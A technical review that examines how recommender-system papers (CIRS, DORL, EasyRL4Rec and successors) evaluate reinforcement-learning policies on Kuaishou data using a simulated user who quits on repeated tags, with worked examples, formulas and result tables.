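The strictness of the KuaiEnv rule depends on how common each tag is. According to the DORL paper, 12 of the 31 categories cover 80 percent of the videos in KuaiRec's training data. If each video had a single tag and videos were spread evenly within the 12 common categories and within the 19 rare ones, two random videos would match about once in 18 times. With N = 1, a user shown completely random videos would leave after about 18 of them on average. With the DORL setting of N = 4, about one recommendation in five would end the session once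 the window was full. The true rates are probably higher, because some videos have several tags and the common categories probably differ in size.

### The rule as a model of leaving

The simulated user quits at the second consecutive video with the same tag, but few people would close a video app because two videos in a row were about food. The Kuaishou logs in the CIRS study don't support a limit that low, since some users watched 50 videos with the same tag within an hour.

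The rule is also deterministic, so the same sequence of items always ends in the same round. A real person might tolerate a repeat one day and leave because of it the next. A more realistic simulator could slightly raise the probability of leaving with each similar item. A policy that occasionally repeated a category would then lose users in some sessions rather than in all of them.

Every simulated user tolerates the same amount of repetition, even though the CIRS user model learns a separate sensitivity to repetition for each user and each item. A policy that correctly gave one user long runs of comedy and another user constant variety would lose the first user immediately. The CIRS experiments can therefore show that a general aversion to repetition helps, but they can't show whether the learned differences between people are right.

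The quit rule covers only redundancy, so how much the user likes the items makes no difference to when they leave. A favourite video that matches a recent item ends the session just as a dull one would. The reverse error may be more serious. A policy could recommend a hundred videos that the user barely watches, and the user would stay to the end as long as no two neighbouring videos shared a tag. Zou and colleagues note that dull feeds also drive shoppers away.

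The simulated user doesn't tire before it exits. An item that passes the check earns the same reward after ten related items as it would have at the start. Gao and colleagues had log evidence that enjoyment falls, but they turned it into a rule for when the user leaves and didn't model the fall itself. A policy tested this way loses no reward for repetition within the limit, but repetition beyond it ends the session, so the policy loses all later reward.

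### The rule as a penalty

Gao and colleagues present the rule as a reflection of how users behave, but they also give it a more modest purpose, "to penalize filter bubbles in evaluation". It serves that second purpose much better. Repeating a user's favourite video would otherwise earn a policy the highest total in KuaiEnv, but under the rule the policy loses the user in the second round.

A simple rule has practical advantages over a realistic one. Other researchers can state it in a sentence, apply it to every method alike and adjust it to see whether a result depends on it. A learned model of leaving would bring back the problem the researchers wanted to avoid, since logs say so little about why sessions end. Yu and colleagues later made the quit condition in EasyRL4Rec adjustable, so that researchers can adapt it to their data. Its crudeness also matters less when the policy trains only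 against the user model and meets the rule for the first time in the test, as in the CIRS and DORL experiments. The policy then has no chance to learn exactly where the limit lies. (The separation isn't perfect, because the DORL researchers tuned the main settings of each method in the same environments.)

Even when the quit rule is treated as a penalty, the size of that penalty depends largely on the maximum session length. Suppose one policy averages 0.9 per round but loses its user in round 10, for a total of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, while a more varied policy averages 0.6 and never loses anyone. The varied policy totals 60 under KuaiEnv's cap of 100 rounds, and 18 under the cap of 30 that Gao and colleagues use in a second test. Under a cap of 10, as in their short VirtualTaobao sessions, it would total only 6, less than the first policy's 8.1. The users and their tastes are identical in all three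 cases, so the choice of cap alone can decide whether variety is worth the lower enjoyment per round.

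## CIRS: a user model with a term for overexposure

The quit rule penalizes repetition only during testing, so Gao and colleagues also changed the user model to discourage repetition during training. CIRS (counterfactual interactive recommender system) adds an overexposure effect, which lowers the predicted satisfaction with an item when the session already contains similar ones. The policy trains on these lower predictions, so it no longer gets as much reward for the fortieth dance video as for the first.

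### From interest to satisfaction

CIRS starts with a static prediction of interest, y, from the DeepFM network. It then computes the overexposure effect e from the items shown earlier in the session, and uses it to reduce the prediction:

e = α β Σ exp( −((t − tₗ) / τ) × dist(i, iₗ) ), summed over the earlier items iₗ

r̂ = y / (1 + e)

where

- t − tₗ is the time since the system recommended the earlier item iₗ.
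- dist(i, iₗ) is the distance between the new item and the earlier one, which is small when they are alike.
- τ, the temperature, sets how slowly the influence of an earlier item fades.
- α is the user's sensitivity to repetition, which the model learns separately for each user.
- β is a factor for the item, which Gao and colleagues call its "unendurableness". They suggest that a pop song has a higher β than a piece of classical music.

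The user in the earlier example has an interest of 0.9 in dance videos. If α × β = 1 and all dance videos have identical tags, so that the distance between them is zero, each earlier dance video adds exactly 1 to e. The predicted satisfaction is then 0.9 for the first dance video, 0.9/2 = 0.45 for the second, 0.9/3 = 0.30 for the third and 0.9/10 = 0.09 for the tenth.

The extra term also improves the estimate of interest. Suppose the log contains three dance videos in a row, with responses of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.30. A static model that minimizes squared error predicts their average, 0.55, for every dance video, which is too low for the first and too high for the other two. If the model predicts 0.7 for cooking, it ranks dance below cooking, and a policy trained on it would repeat cooking instead. CIRS can fit all three responses with an interest of 0.9 and a decline due to repetition.

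When α and β are positive, repetition can only lower satisfaction, and the first repeat lowers it most. The formula can't represent a listener who comes to like a song by hearing it again, or a viewer who enjoys ten football clips equally and then suddenly wants no more. It also counts every earlier recommendation, whether the user watched the video to the end or skipped it after a second.

Because α belongs to the user and β to the item, the ratio between two users' overexposure effects is the same for every topic. If Ann's α is twice Ben's, her overexposure effect is twice his for any given session, whether the videos are about football or dance. The model can't represent one person who tires quickly of football but not of dance and another with the opposite pattern.

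### How earlier items fade

The formula multiplies elapsed time by distance, so the effect of similar items fades more slowly than that of dissimilar ones. The table uses an invented τ of 5 rounds to show how much one earlier item adds to the sum before α and β scale it.

| Distance from the new item | Shown 1 round ago | Shown 5 rounds ago | Shown 20 rounds ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
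| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

When the distance is zero, elapsed time has no effect, because the product is zero however long ago the item appeared, and exp(0) = 1. An identical item from the first round therefore counts as much in round 100 as in round 2. The user never recovers from that exposure within the session, whereas in the bandit model of Liu and colleagues, enjoyment recovers during a break.

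This conflicts with the log study in the same paper, where satisfaction was higher when more time had passed since the last video with the same tag. How often the conflict arises depends on the distance measure. Detailed item features would rarely put two different videos at distance zero, but a measure based only on Kuaishou's 31 tags would often do so. At any non-zero distance, the effect fades somewhat over time. The sum covers only the current session, so the effect disappears when a new one begins.

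Recent items count even when they differ from the new one. In the table, a dissimilar item from the previous round adds 0.67, more than the 0.61 from a fairly similar item five rounds ago. With a very large τ, every earlier item would add almost 1 whatever its topic, so e would measure the length of the session rather than repetition. Predictions for dance, cooking and travel would then fall by the same proportion, apart from differences in β, and the policy would not be rewarded for varying its recommendations.

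### Training on the policy's own session

The exposure recorded in the logs resulted from an earlier recommender's choices. A new policy produces different sessions, so during training CIRS recomputes the overexposure effect from the items the new policy has recommended. It keeps the learned α and β but multiplies the effect by a scale, γ*, which Gao and colleagues fix at 10 in all their experiments. It also replaces τ with a separate temperature, τ*, because time is in seconds in the logs and in rounds in the simulated sessions.

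With α × β = 1 and a scale of 10, the predicted reward for the second dance video is 0.9/11, or about 0.08, compared with 0.45 on the original scale. The reward for the third is about 0.04. The next table shows the total predicted reward over ten rounds for the three policies from the first worked example, using both scales. It assumes that different topics are too far apart to affect each other.

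| Policy | Static user model | With overexposure, scale of 1 | With overexposure, scale of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance every round | 9.0 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| Dance and cooking in turn | 8.0 | 3.65 | 1.91 |
| Dance, cooking and travel in turn | 7.5 | 4.26 | 2.53 |

Both versions of the term reverse the static model's ranking and put rotation first. The scale does not change the ranking here because the effect is already strong at α × β = 1.

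With a weaker effect, the scale can change which item the policy should recommend. If α × β = 0.05, the fitted model predicts 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, for a second dance video, compared with 0.7 for cooking. During training, the same dance video earns only 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, so the policy learns to switch to cooking. Gao and colleagues call this reward "counterfactual satisfaction", the satisfaction the user would report after a session that never took place. With the scale at 10, it is the model's estimate with a much heavier penalty for repetition. Some rescaling may be reasonable, because a logged session can contain far more videos than a simulated one and so produce larger sums, but the researchers set the value of 10 by hand.

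The totals in the last two columns depend only on how often each topic appears. A session with four dance videos, then three cooking, then three travel gets the same total reward as the rotation, because the overexposure effect of identical items never fades and unrelated items add nothing to it. Yet the KuaiEnv user would leave that session in the second round. The policy can still learn to space similar items out, for two reasons. Discounting makes early rewards worth more, and the first video on each topic gets the highest reward, so a discounted policy shows each topic once before repeating any. When items are similar but not identical, their overexposure effect also fades with time, so waiting before showing another one increases the reward.

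### How the policy learns from the lower rewards

CIRS trains the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward from the rest of the session. After each recommendation, PPO adds the reward to the critic's new estimate and compares the total with the previous estimate. If a second dance video brings a reward of 0.08 and the total is lower than the previous estimate, PPO makes that recommendation less likely in similar situations.

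The algorithm also includes the differences from later rounds, with decreasing weight. A dance video that earned a high reward can therefore still lose credit for reducing the reward from the next dance video.

PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, which keeps a few bad sessions from undoing everything the policy has learned. With a limit of 20 percent, for instance, once the probability of a choice had fallen from 30 to 24 percent in an update, lowering it further would no longer improve the training objective.

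CIRS uses a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to summarize the session for the policy. Before an item's features enter the summary, a gate adjusts each feature based on the item and the user's response to it. The summary can therefore retain different information about a dance video the user enjoyed and one they skipped, even though the overexposure formula treats both the same.

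### What the causal graph adds

Gao and colleagues base the formula on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which. In their graph of a traditional recommender, the user and the item determine satisfaction directly. In the CIRS graph, the user and the item determine interest, which raises satisfaction, and the item also determines the overexposure effect, which lowers it. During training, CIRS cuts the arrow from the item to the overexposure effect and sets the effect to the value computed from the policy's own session. In causal inference, this is called an intervention.

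In practice, the intervention means putting a different history into almost the same formula. A programmer could do this without the graph, but the graph makes explicit the assumption that repetition must affect satisfaction in the same way whether the old recommender or the new policy caused it. The model can learn that effect from the logs only if it accounts for everything that influenced both repetition and satisfaction.

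The graph omits two such influences, scrolling speed and mood, as well as how the old recommender chose what to display. That recommender probably showed more dance videos to people who liked dance, so interest affected exposure. Because its formula includes y, CIRS can account for this when the user's interest is stable, but not during a temporary craze. Someone who binges on dance videos for an evening has both unusually high interest and high exposure. Since the model treats interest as fixed, it would estimate that repetition hardly bothers this person, and a policy trained on it could keep recommending dance after the craze had passed.

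### What the learned sensitivities measure

In KuaiEnv, Gao and colleagues found that the learned α rose with user activity and the learned β with item popularity. They conclude that active users tire more easily because they have already seen a lot of similar content, and that popular videos are harder to endure when overexposed. They say this explains why popular items go out of date quickly.

The first result could reflect scrolling speed, since the model could assign fast scrollers a high α even if they weren't bored. Differences in the amount of data could produce both results. Training adjusts the parameters of active users and popular videos more often, so those values can move further from their starting points. If all sensitivities began near zero, active users and popular videos would end up with larger ones whether or not they differed in boredom.

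The fitting method makes α and β harder to interpret. For VirtualTaobao, CIRS minimizes the squared difference between predicted and recorded satisfaction. For KuaiEnv, it uses a ranking loss that rewards the model for scoring a logged item above a randomly drawn one. The printed formula for this loss doesn't include the watching ratio. The fitting therefore doesn't directly use the drop in watching that motivated the overexposure term, unless the researchers first limited the logs to well-watched videos or their code differs from the formula.

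A ranking loss also does little to constrain the size of a prediction. A video with a score of 0.9 may rank near the top without the score meaning that the user would watch 90 percent of it. Dividing by 1 + e lowers a score only if the score is positive. With e = 1, a score of −0.6 would rise to −0.3, and repetition would make the item look better. An implementation with this loss therefore has to keep interest scores above zero.

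### Results in VirtualTaobao and KuaiEnv

Gao and colleagues compared CIRS with static recommenders and with random recommendation. They also tested "CIRS w/o CI", an ablation that uses the same training method without the overexposure term, which makes it the fairest test of what the term contributes. Each evaluation covered 100 simulated sessions under the quit rule, capped at 50 rounds in VirtualTaobao and 100 in KuaiEnv.

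CIRS achieved the highest cumulative satisfaction at the main settings. The researchers attribute this to a balance between satisfying the user in each round and keeping the session going.

In VirtualTaobao, performance degraded without the overexposure term, which suggests that the term was useful. But in KuaiEnv, the version without it reached the full 100 rounds after about 160 training epochs, as CIRS did.

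Luck can't explain this. By the rough estimate in the previous section, two random KuaiEnv videos share a tag about once in 18 times, so a random policy would get through a whole session without a match only about once in 290 attempts. The ablation had learned to avoid consecutive videos with the same tag, although its user model predicted no loss from repeating tags. Something else must have discouraged repetition, perhaps the way training sessions ended.

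The KuaiEnv result therefore doesn't show that a policy needs the overexposure term to keep this user from leaving. When two policies both reach round 100, their cumulative satisfaction can differ only through the average reward per round, so CIRS could outscore the ablation only by choosing videos that users liked more.

*ROLeR* (2024), which describes a later recommender of the same kind, includes CIRS as a baseline in environments based on KuaiRec and KuaiRand. CIRS, DORL and ROLeR all came close to the maximum of 30 rounds there, so CIRS can also keep simulated users in experiments outside its own paper. In two other datasets, Coat and Yahoo, the categories overlap less and every baseline easily reached the maximum, so an overexposure term couldn't have made sessions longer.

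### Users who quit sooner

Gao and colleagues then varied how sensitive the simulated users were by changing the distance threshold, d_Q, in VirtualTaobao and the window, N, in KuaiEnv. CIRS beat every baseline when users were tolerant. When d_Q or N was 4 or more, CIRS and its ablation did no better than the other baselines, and sometimes did worse. When either parameter was 5, both methods did worse than the static models whose predictions they had trained on.

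The static recommenders performed about the same at every level of sensitivity, because even tolerant users soon left them. CIRS lost its advantage because its own performance dropped. The researchers' explanation is that an extremely picky user gives reinforcement learning no chance to explore and then exploit what it finds.

In VirtualTaobao, the geometry of the item space explains most of the failure. If the items' coordinates run from 0 to 1, a user with d_Q = 5 always leaves by the third round, so at most two items earn a reward. A static recommender that puts the user's favourite first is well suited to such a short session, and training a policy to look further ahead brings no benefit.

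At d_Q = 4, a long session is possible but extremely difficult. With a window of five, any six consecutive items must all be at least 4.0 apart. The squared distances between their fifteen pairs must therefore add up to at least 240, and the maximum for six points in this space is 243. To keep the user, a policy would have to spread its items almost as widely as the space allows, which leaves little freedom to choose items the user likes.

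This excuse doesn't apply to KuaiEnv, which has 31 categories. Even with N = 5, a policy can keep the user by rotating through six videos on different topics. The overexposure term may be a poor guide to a rule that ends the session, because its formula can't represent a cutoff. In the formula, the effect of a similar but not identical video declines gradually, so a policy that repeats a topic after five rounds loses only part of the reward for that video. In the test, the same repeat ends the session, and the policy loses all later rewards as well.

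The *ROLeR* result suggests that CIRS doesn't always fail with a wider window. If *ROLeR* kept the DORL test's window of four, CIRS can handle that window in sessions of 30 rounds, at least when tuned for that length.

### A model and a test built on the same idea

The overexposure term lowers the reward for an item that resembles recent ones, and the quit rule ends the session when such an item appears. The researchers designed both around the same idea of what bores people, so a policy trained with the term should do well under the rule, even if real people respond to repetition in some other way. The experiments are good evidence that a penalty for similarity can train a policy to avoid similarity, but much weaker evidence that CIRS has learned from the logs how boredom works.

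Gao and colleagues searched over combinations of the temperatures τ and τ* and plotted the cumulative satisfaction that each achieved in KuaiEnv. They report that suitable pairs improved on the version without the overexposure term, so other pairs may not have. The quit rule affects every score in that plot, so choosing the temperatures by those scores lets the rule influence the penalty used in training, even though the logs contain no such rule.

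To check whether the learned sensitivities matter, a researcher could replace α and β with a single value shared by all users and items, tune it, and run the same tests. This uniform version might match or beat CIRS, because every simulated user has the same limit.

The paper's title also claims that CIRS bursts filter bubbles, and Feng and colleagues describe it as a system that reduces them. Cumulative satisfaction measures this only indirectly. With N = 1, a policy that alternated between dance and food for 100 rounds would keep its user to the end, and so pass the test for avoiding filter bubbles while showing only two topics. The overexposure term discourages this, because the penalty accumulates with each return to a topic, but we couldn't tell from the score alone whether the policy had found a wider range of content.

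A policy can still exploit a user model that has an overexposure term. The model detects repetition only through its distance measure, so two nearly identical clips with different tags, such as "dance" and "music", can both earn high rewards. The policy can also exploit errors in α. Suppose a new user has an α of 0.01 because the model has little data about them, and β is 1. Even with the scale of 10, successive dance videos earn 0.90, 0.82 and 0.75, all above the 0.70 for cooking. A policy that takes the highest reward each time would show three dance videos before switching, but the KuaiEnv user would leave at the second one. The learned α was lowest for the least active users, so CIRS may give them the most repetitive recommendations.

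## Ten policies scored by when the user quits: the DORL experiments

A year after CIRS, Gao and colleagues compared ten recommendation methods under a stricter quit rule. One was their new method, DORL (debiased model-based offline reinforcement learning). Its user model has no term for repetition, but DORL still kept the simulated users longest and collected the most total reward in both environments. The published results split each total into session length and reward per round, which shows where DORL's lead came from.

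### The test

In the KuaiRec environment, the reward is the watching ratio from the nearly full table. The KuaiRand environment starts from 1,186,059 videos that Kuaishou inserted at random into the feeds of 27,285 users, and the reward is whether the user clicks. Random insertion avoids the old recommender's bias, but these videos cover only 0.57 percent of the possible user-video pairs. According to *ROLeR*, a model fitted to the test data supplies the reward. A KuaiRand score therefore largely measures how well a policy does with a second fitted model. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) still uses a KuaiRand environment, with a 30-round limit and an exit for repeated tags, and describes its scores as simulated performance rather than observed engagement.

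The quit rule has the DORL settings given earlier: a window of four videos (M = 0, N = 4), a limit of 30 rounds and no repeated videos. A policy must therefore recommend videos from at least five categories to keep the user for all 30 rounds.

The ten methods are:

- **UCB** (upper confidence bound) raises the predicted reward of videos it is unsure about, then recommends the highest.
- **ε-greedy** recommends the video with the highest predicted reward, except for a fixed share of random picks.
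- **SQN** (self-supervised Q-learning) trains one network both to predict the next logged item and to estimate long-term reward, and recommends by the second estimate.
- **CRR** (critic regularized regression) learns from logged choices that it estimates to be good and avoids choices outside the logs.
- **CQL** (conservative Q-learning) lowers the estimated value of choices that the logs don't contain.
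- **BCQ** (batch-constrained Q-learning) learns only from choices that the logs support with high confidence.
- **MBPO** (model-based policy optimization) trains a policy on the user model's predictions as they stand.
- **IPS** (inverse propensity scoring) does the same after reweighting the logs to correct for unequal exposure.
- **MOPO** (model-based offline policy optimization) subtracts a penalty where the user model is uncertain.
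- **DORL** keeps MOPO's penalty and adds a term for variety in the logs.

UCB and ε-greedy use the user model without planning ahead. SQN, CRR, CQL and BCQ are "model-free", meaning they learn from the logs without a user model. The remaining four policies train by reinforcement learning against the same DeepFM user model, so differences between them come from the training method.

Gao and colleagues ran 100 simulated sessions after each of 200 training epochs and averaged the results over all the epochs. Averaging this way favours methods that learn quickly. DORL eventually reached the full 30 rounds in KuaiRec, but its average session length is 26.7 rounds because the early epochs count.

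The last column in each table is majority category domination (MCD), the share of recommended videos that belong to the categories dominant in the training data.

**KuaiRec**

| Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 3.61 | 0.853 | 4.2 | 0.811 |
| ε-greedy | 3.52 | 0.828 | 4.2 | 0.823 |
| SQN | 4.67 | 0.913 | 5.1 | 0.686 |
| CRR | 4.16 | 0.895 | 4.7 | 0.865 |
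| CQL | 2.51 | 0.684 | 3.2 | 0.386 |
| BCQ | 2.12 | 0.708 | 3.0 | 0.667 |
| MBPO | 12.04 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 |
| IPS | 12.83 | 0.767 | 16.7 | 0.215 |
| MOPO | 11.43 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 |
| DORL | 20.49 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |

**KuaiRand**

| Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.65 | 0.372 | 4.4 | 0.789 |
| ε-greedy | 1.71 | 0.351 | 4.9 | 0.773 |
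| SQN | 0.91 | 0.182 | 4.6 | 0.621 |
| CRR | 1.48 | 0.226 | 6.6 | 0.733 |
| CQL | 2.03 | 0.226 | 9.0 | 0.778 |
| BCQ | 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.0 | 0.998 |
| MBPO | 10.93 | 0.431 | 25.3 | 0.306 |
| IPS | 3.63 | 0.216 | 16.8 | 0.201 |
| MOPO | 10.93 | 0.437 | 25.0 | 0.343 |
| DORL | 11.85 | 0.428 | 27.6 | 0.296 |

### Longer sessions or better videos

On KuaiRec, DORL's total reward is 70 percent higher than MBPO's. Its sessions are 71 percent longer and its reward per round is almost the same, so its lead comes entirely from longer sessions. MOPO earns 16 percent more per round than MBPO, but its users quit about three rounds sooner, so its total is 5 percent lower.

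If users couldn't leave and every policy kept up its average reward per round for 30 rounds, SQN would come first with a total of 27.4, compared with 26.8 for MOPO and 23.0 for DORL. This calculation favours methods with short sessions, because no video can appear twice and a policy gradually uses up the user's favourites. SQN's average covers only about five rounds before users leave, while DORL's covers nearly 27 rounds.

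MOPO's short sessions support the earlier concern that a penalty on uncertainty could increase repetition by steering the policy towards familiar categories. When Gao and colleagues increased the penalty on KuaiRec, both the reward per round and the share of videos from dominant categories rose.

The model-based methods are much closer together on KuaiRand, apart from IPS, which earns only half as much per round as the others. The researchers attribute this to the high variance of its reweighting. DORL's total is 8 percent above those of MBPO and MOPO, again because its sessions are longer. The paper prints a spread of about 1.0 around each of these three totals, roughly the size of DORL's lead. The spread is probably over epochs, in which case it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained. *ROLeR* and *DARLR* (2025) print the same averages for MOPO and DORL,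 to more decimal places, so they appear to have reused the original results rather than retraining the policies.

*ROLeR* also includes, for comparison, a policy trained on the true rewards from the test environment. On KuaiRec, this policy earned a total reward of 36.75, although its sessions lasted only 23.6 rounds. Its average of 1.56 per round was about twice DORL's. If DORL kept every user for all 30 rounds at its current average per round, its total would rise by only 2.5. Wrong predictions about individual videos therefore seem to reduce DORL's total reward far more than early exits do.

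The way DORL summarizes a session also affects its total. It averages the features and rewards of recent items, which discards their order. When *ROLeR* replaced the average with an attention network, which can use the order, DORL's total on KuaiRec rose from 20.5 to 22.5, a gain larger than the gap between MBPO and MOPO.

### Popular categories and repeated categories

The dominant categories are the popular ones that together cover 80 percent of the training videos (12 of 31 categories in KuaiRec and 13 of 46 in KuaiRand). A policy that recommended training videos at random would therefore have an MCD of about 0.8, close to the figures for UCB and ε-greedy.

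This qualifies the paper's main claim, that caution in reinforcement learning causes a "Matthew effect" in which popular categories grow more popular. On KuaiRec, MOPO's MCD is 0.479, which is higher than MBPO's but far below 0.8. MOPO recommends dominant categories less often than random picks from the training videos would, so the effect appears only in comparison with other trained policies.

If each video had one category and a policy showed all categories equally often, its MCD would be 12/31, or 0.39, on KuaiRec and 13/46, or 0.28, on KuaiRand. DORL's MCDs of 0.379 and 0.296 are consistent with an even spread, though many uneven mixtures would give the same numbers.

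MCD doesn't predict when users leave. On KuaiRec, DORL's MCD is slightly higher than MBPO's, yet its sessions last 11 rounds longer. CQL's MCD is almost identical to DORL's, but its users quit after three rounds. IPS has the lowest MCD, but its sessions are ten rounds shorter than DORL's.

The two measures differ because MCD reflects how much a policy favours dominant categories over the rest of the catalogue, while the quit rule penalizes only repeating a category within a short window. A policy that rotated through dance, comedy, food, sport and music, all dominant categories, would have an MCD of 1 and keep its user for the full 30 rounds. A policy that recommended only beekeeping videos would have an MCD of 0 and lose the user in the second round.

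*ROLeR* advises keeping MCD below 0.5, since methods with higher values tend to have short sessions. But its own reference policy, with an MCD of 0.559, had the highest total on KuaiRec.

### A bonus for variety in the logs

DORL trains its policy on an adjusted reward:

r̃ = r̂ − λ₁ P_U + λ₂ P_E

where

- r̂ is the reward that the user model predicts.
- P_U is the model's uncertainty about that prediction.
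- P_E is the entropy term, which is higher when the logged recommender's next choices were more varied.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two terms.

With λ₂ = 0, this is MOPO's reward, and with both weights at zero it is MBPO's.

Suppose the policy has just recommended videos 3, 7 and 8. To calculate P_E, DORL searches all users' logs for places where those three appeared in a row, in any order, and counts which videos came next. If four videos followed equally often, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one video followed nine times in ten and another followed once in ten, the entropy is 0.33. DORL does the same for shorter and longer runs of recent items, adds the results and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. Because P_E depends on the session so far, every candidate for the next recommendation gets the same bonus. A policy can increase the bonus only by choosing videos that lead to higher-entropy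 states later. Gao and colleagues justify the term by arguing that where the old recommender offered only a few items, the log may not show what users would have liked.

This calculation has no term for boredom, or even for categories. Yet when the researchers increased λ₂, sessions grew longer and MCD fell in both environments. They attribute this to "counterfactual exploration", in which the policy moves towards parts of the logs where recommendations were varied.

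That explanation is incomplete, because spreading recommendations widely isn't enough to keep this user. If each video had one category and a policy picked categories at random with equal probability, it would last a calculated average of about 9 rounds on KuaiRec and 12 on KuaiRand before repeating a recent category by chance. MBPO, which has no variety term, averages 15.6 and 25.3, so it must have learned to avoid recent categories, as the version of CIRS without the overexposure term did. UCB and ε-greedy use predictions from the same kind of model and last four or five rounds.

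The simplest explanation is that repetition also ended the simulated sessions used in training. Gao and colleagues kept the test environments out of training, but they used the exit rule to divide the logs for the model-free methods and may have applied it to simulated sessions too. If so, the entropy term could lengthen sessions merely because it is positive. Each extra round would add a bonus without changing the difference in reward between a favourite video and a mediocre one, so a policy would recommend somewhat less enjoyable videos to avoid an exit.

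The chosen weights fit this account. On KuaiRec, the researchers set λ₂ to 5, so the bonus could be worth up to 5 per round, several times the typical reward from a video, and DORL's sessions are 11 rounds longer than MBPO's. On KuaiRand, they set λ₂ to 0.05, which adds little to a reward of about 0.43, and DORL's sessions are only two rounds longer. A researcher could test this by replacing the entropy term with a constant of the same average size. If sessions grew just as long, the variety in the logs would explain little of the increase.

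KuaiRec's sparse training log is another reason to doubt that the entropy term works mainly by measuring variety. The log has 12.5 million views, but its videos form about 58 million possible pairs, so most pairs appear in a row rarely or never, and runs of three are rarer still. A run that occurs once has only one recorded successor and an entropy of zero. The term therefore probably depends mostly on the latest video. It would tend to favour popular videos, because they appear more often in the log and have had more chances to precede different ones. DORL is meant to do the opposite, and the fall in MCD shows that some other effect outweighed this tendency.

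*Reward Balancing Revisited* provides independent evidence from KuaiRand. Its method combines the entropy term with a variant that samples items from the whole session so far, not just the latest ones. Removing both terms shortened sessions from 28.8 to 26.8 rounds and reduced total reward from 14.09 to 11.25. Most of that loss came from reward per round, which fell from 0.488 to 0.419. The effect on length is similar to DORL's small lead in the same environment. The entropy term alone gave longer sessions than the variant alone, which the researchers attribute to the entropy term's stricter demand for diversity.

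### Why learning from the logs alone fails

With the four model-free methods, users quit after only three to five rounds on KuaiRec and two to nine on KuaiRand. SQN and CRR have the highest rewards per round on KuaiRec, and BCQ's reward per round nearly matches that of the model-based methods on KuaiRand. But the sessions are so short that none of the four methods reaches a total reward of 5.

Gao and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning the exit rule from sparse logs. A policy with a user model can practise on as many simulated sessions as it needs, but a model-free method has only the recorded sequences. Dividing those sequences by the exit rule probably made the task harder. If the logged feed had been random, the rule would have cut it after about six videos on average, based on the earlier rough estimate of matching tags in KuaiEnv. The real users had kept watching after many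 of those cuts, so their behaviour did not show that repeating the category was a mistake.

*ROLeR* offers a different explanation, which is that these methods stay close to the logged recommender's choices, and this limits what they can recommend. That recommender served real people, who don't leave whenever a category returns within five videos, so a faithful imitation of it would soon break the rule. More data would not solve this problem, though it might solve the one Gao and colleagues describe.

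BCQ on KuaiRec and CQL on KuaiRand also seem to have failed at something more basic, responding to individual users. BCQ's sessions last exactly 3 rounds in every epoch, always with an MCD of two thirds. CQL's last exactly 9 rounds, with an MCD of seven ninths. Most likely, each policy recommended the same short list to everyone, with two of BCQ's three videos and seven of CQL's nine from dominant categories. If so, their early exits are weak evidence about whether the exit rule can be learned from logs.

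### When the user forgets sooner

Other model-based methods beat DORL when the quit rule considers only the previous video, but DORL wins once the window is longer than three. This fits the KuaiRec averages. At 0.767 per round, DORL can earn about 23.0 in a full session, a total MOPO would match in 26 rounds at 0.892 per round. If users object only to two similar videos in a row, MOPO has a good chance of keeping them that long, and its higher average then puts it ahead. With a longer window, users quit too early for MOPO's higher average to make up for the lost rounds.

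The researchers chose the main test's window of four by hand. It is the shortest window at which they report that DORL comes first.

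## When the quit rule becomes part of training: EasyRL4Rec and later benchmarks

A quit rule applied only when scoring a finished policy exposes repetition that the policy learned in training. If the rule also ends training sessions, it changes which policy is best, even when the user model has no term for boredom. The papers that follow DORL mostly describe the rule as part of evaluation, but some of their results are hard to explain unless training sessions ended early too.

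### How an exit changes the best policy

The user in the first worked example has static interests of 0.9 in dance, 0.7 in cooking and 0.6 in travel, and sessions of ten rounds. The policy has shown dance and then cooking, and must choose the third video. If training sessions always last ten rounds, another dance video earns 0.9 and a travel video earns 0.6. The choice has no effect on later rewards, so training favours dance.

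If a training session instead ends without reward when a video matches either of the two before it, the dance video earns 0. The travel video earns 0.6 and allows the rotation to continue for seven more rounds worth 5.3, for a total of 5.9. The user model predicts the same satisfaction for each video with or without this rule.

In the usual notation, the value of recommending item a in state s is

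Q(s, a) = r̂(u, a) + γ V(s′) if the user stays, and 0 if the item makes the user leave

where V(s′) is the most reward that the policy can still collect from the next state. Without exits, and with repeats allowed, V(s′) is the same whatever the policy recommends, so only the predicted reward r̂ matters. With exits, V(s′) depends on which categories the policy can safely show next.

A policy that achieves long sessions in a test may therefore have learned to avoid repetition from the quit rule itself, unless it trained without exits. In that case, it can have learned this only from its rewards, which is what the overexposure term in CIRS is for.

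### Where training sessions end

In the DORL paper, Gao and colleagues define the training problem by its states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor, with no condition for ending a session. Yet MBPO and the CIRS ablation, both trained on static predictions, learned to vary the categories they recommended, which would make sense if the quit rule also ended sessions during training.

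*ROLeR* leaves the same gap. Its policy kept KuaiRec users for about 20 rounds after a single epoch of training, more than twice the rough estimate for random categories. The paper credits a more precise understanding of the environment, but better predictions of how much a user likes each video can't explain the longer sessions, because whether a video makes the user leave depends on the tags of the four videos before it, which those predictions don't use. The reference policy that trained on the true rewards also had shorter sessions than ROLeR's policy. *DARLR* describes such reference policies as "trained in the testing environments". If that is literally true, the quit rule ended their training sessions.

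In EasyRL4Rec, Yu and colleagues introduce the quit mechanism to make evaluation more realistic. Their sample training code receives a signal after each recommendation showing whether the session has ended, so the training loop can handle exits, but the sample doesn't show what triggers them. The published code of CIRS, DORL and EasyRL4Rec could confirm whether the quit rule also ends sessions during training. The EasyRL4Rec results already strongly suggest that it does.

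### Three evaluation modes and a loop of five videos

EasyRL4Rec offers three ways to score a policy:

| Mode | Can the policy repeat an item? | What ends the session? |
|---|---|---|
| FreeB | yes | the quit rule |
| NX_0_ | no | the quit rule |
| NX_X_ | no | a fixed number of rounds, X |

Scoring the same policy in the last two modes would show how much of its total depends on exits. Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison or state which mode produced their tables. (A fourth combination, with repeats and no quit rule, is missing from the library. It would let a policy show a user's favourite video in every round, and so display the original fault in full.)

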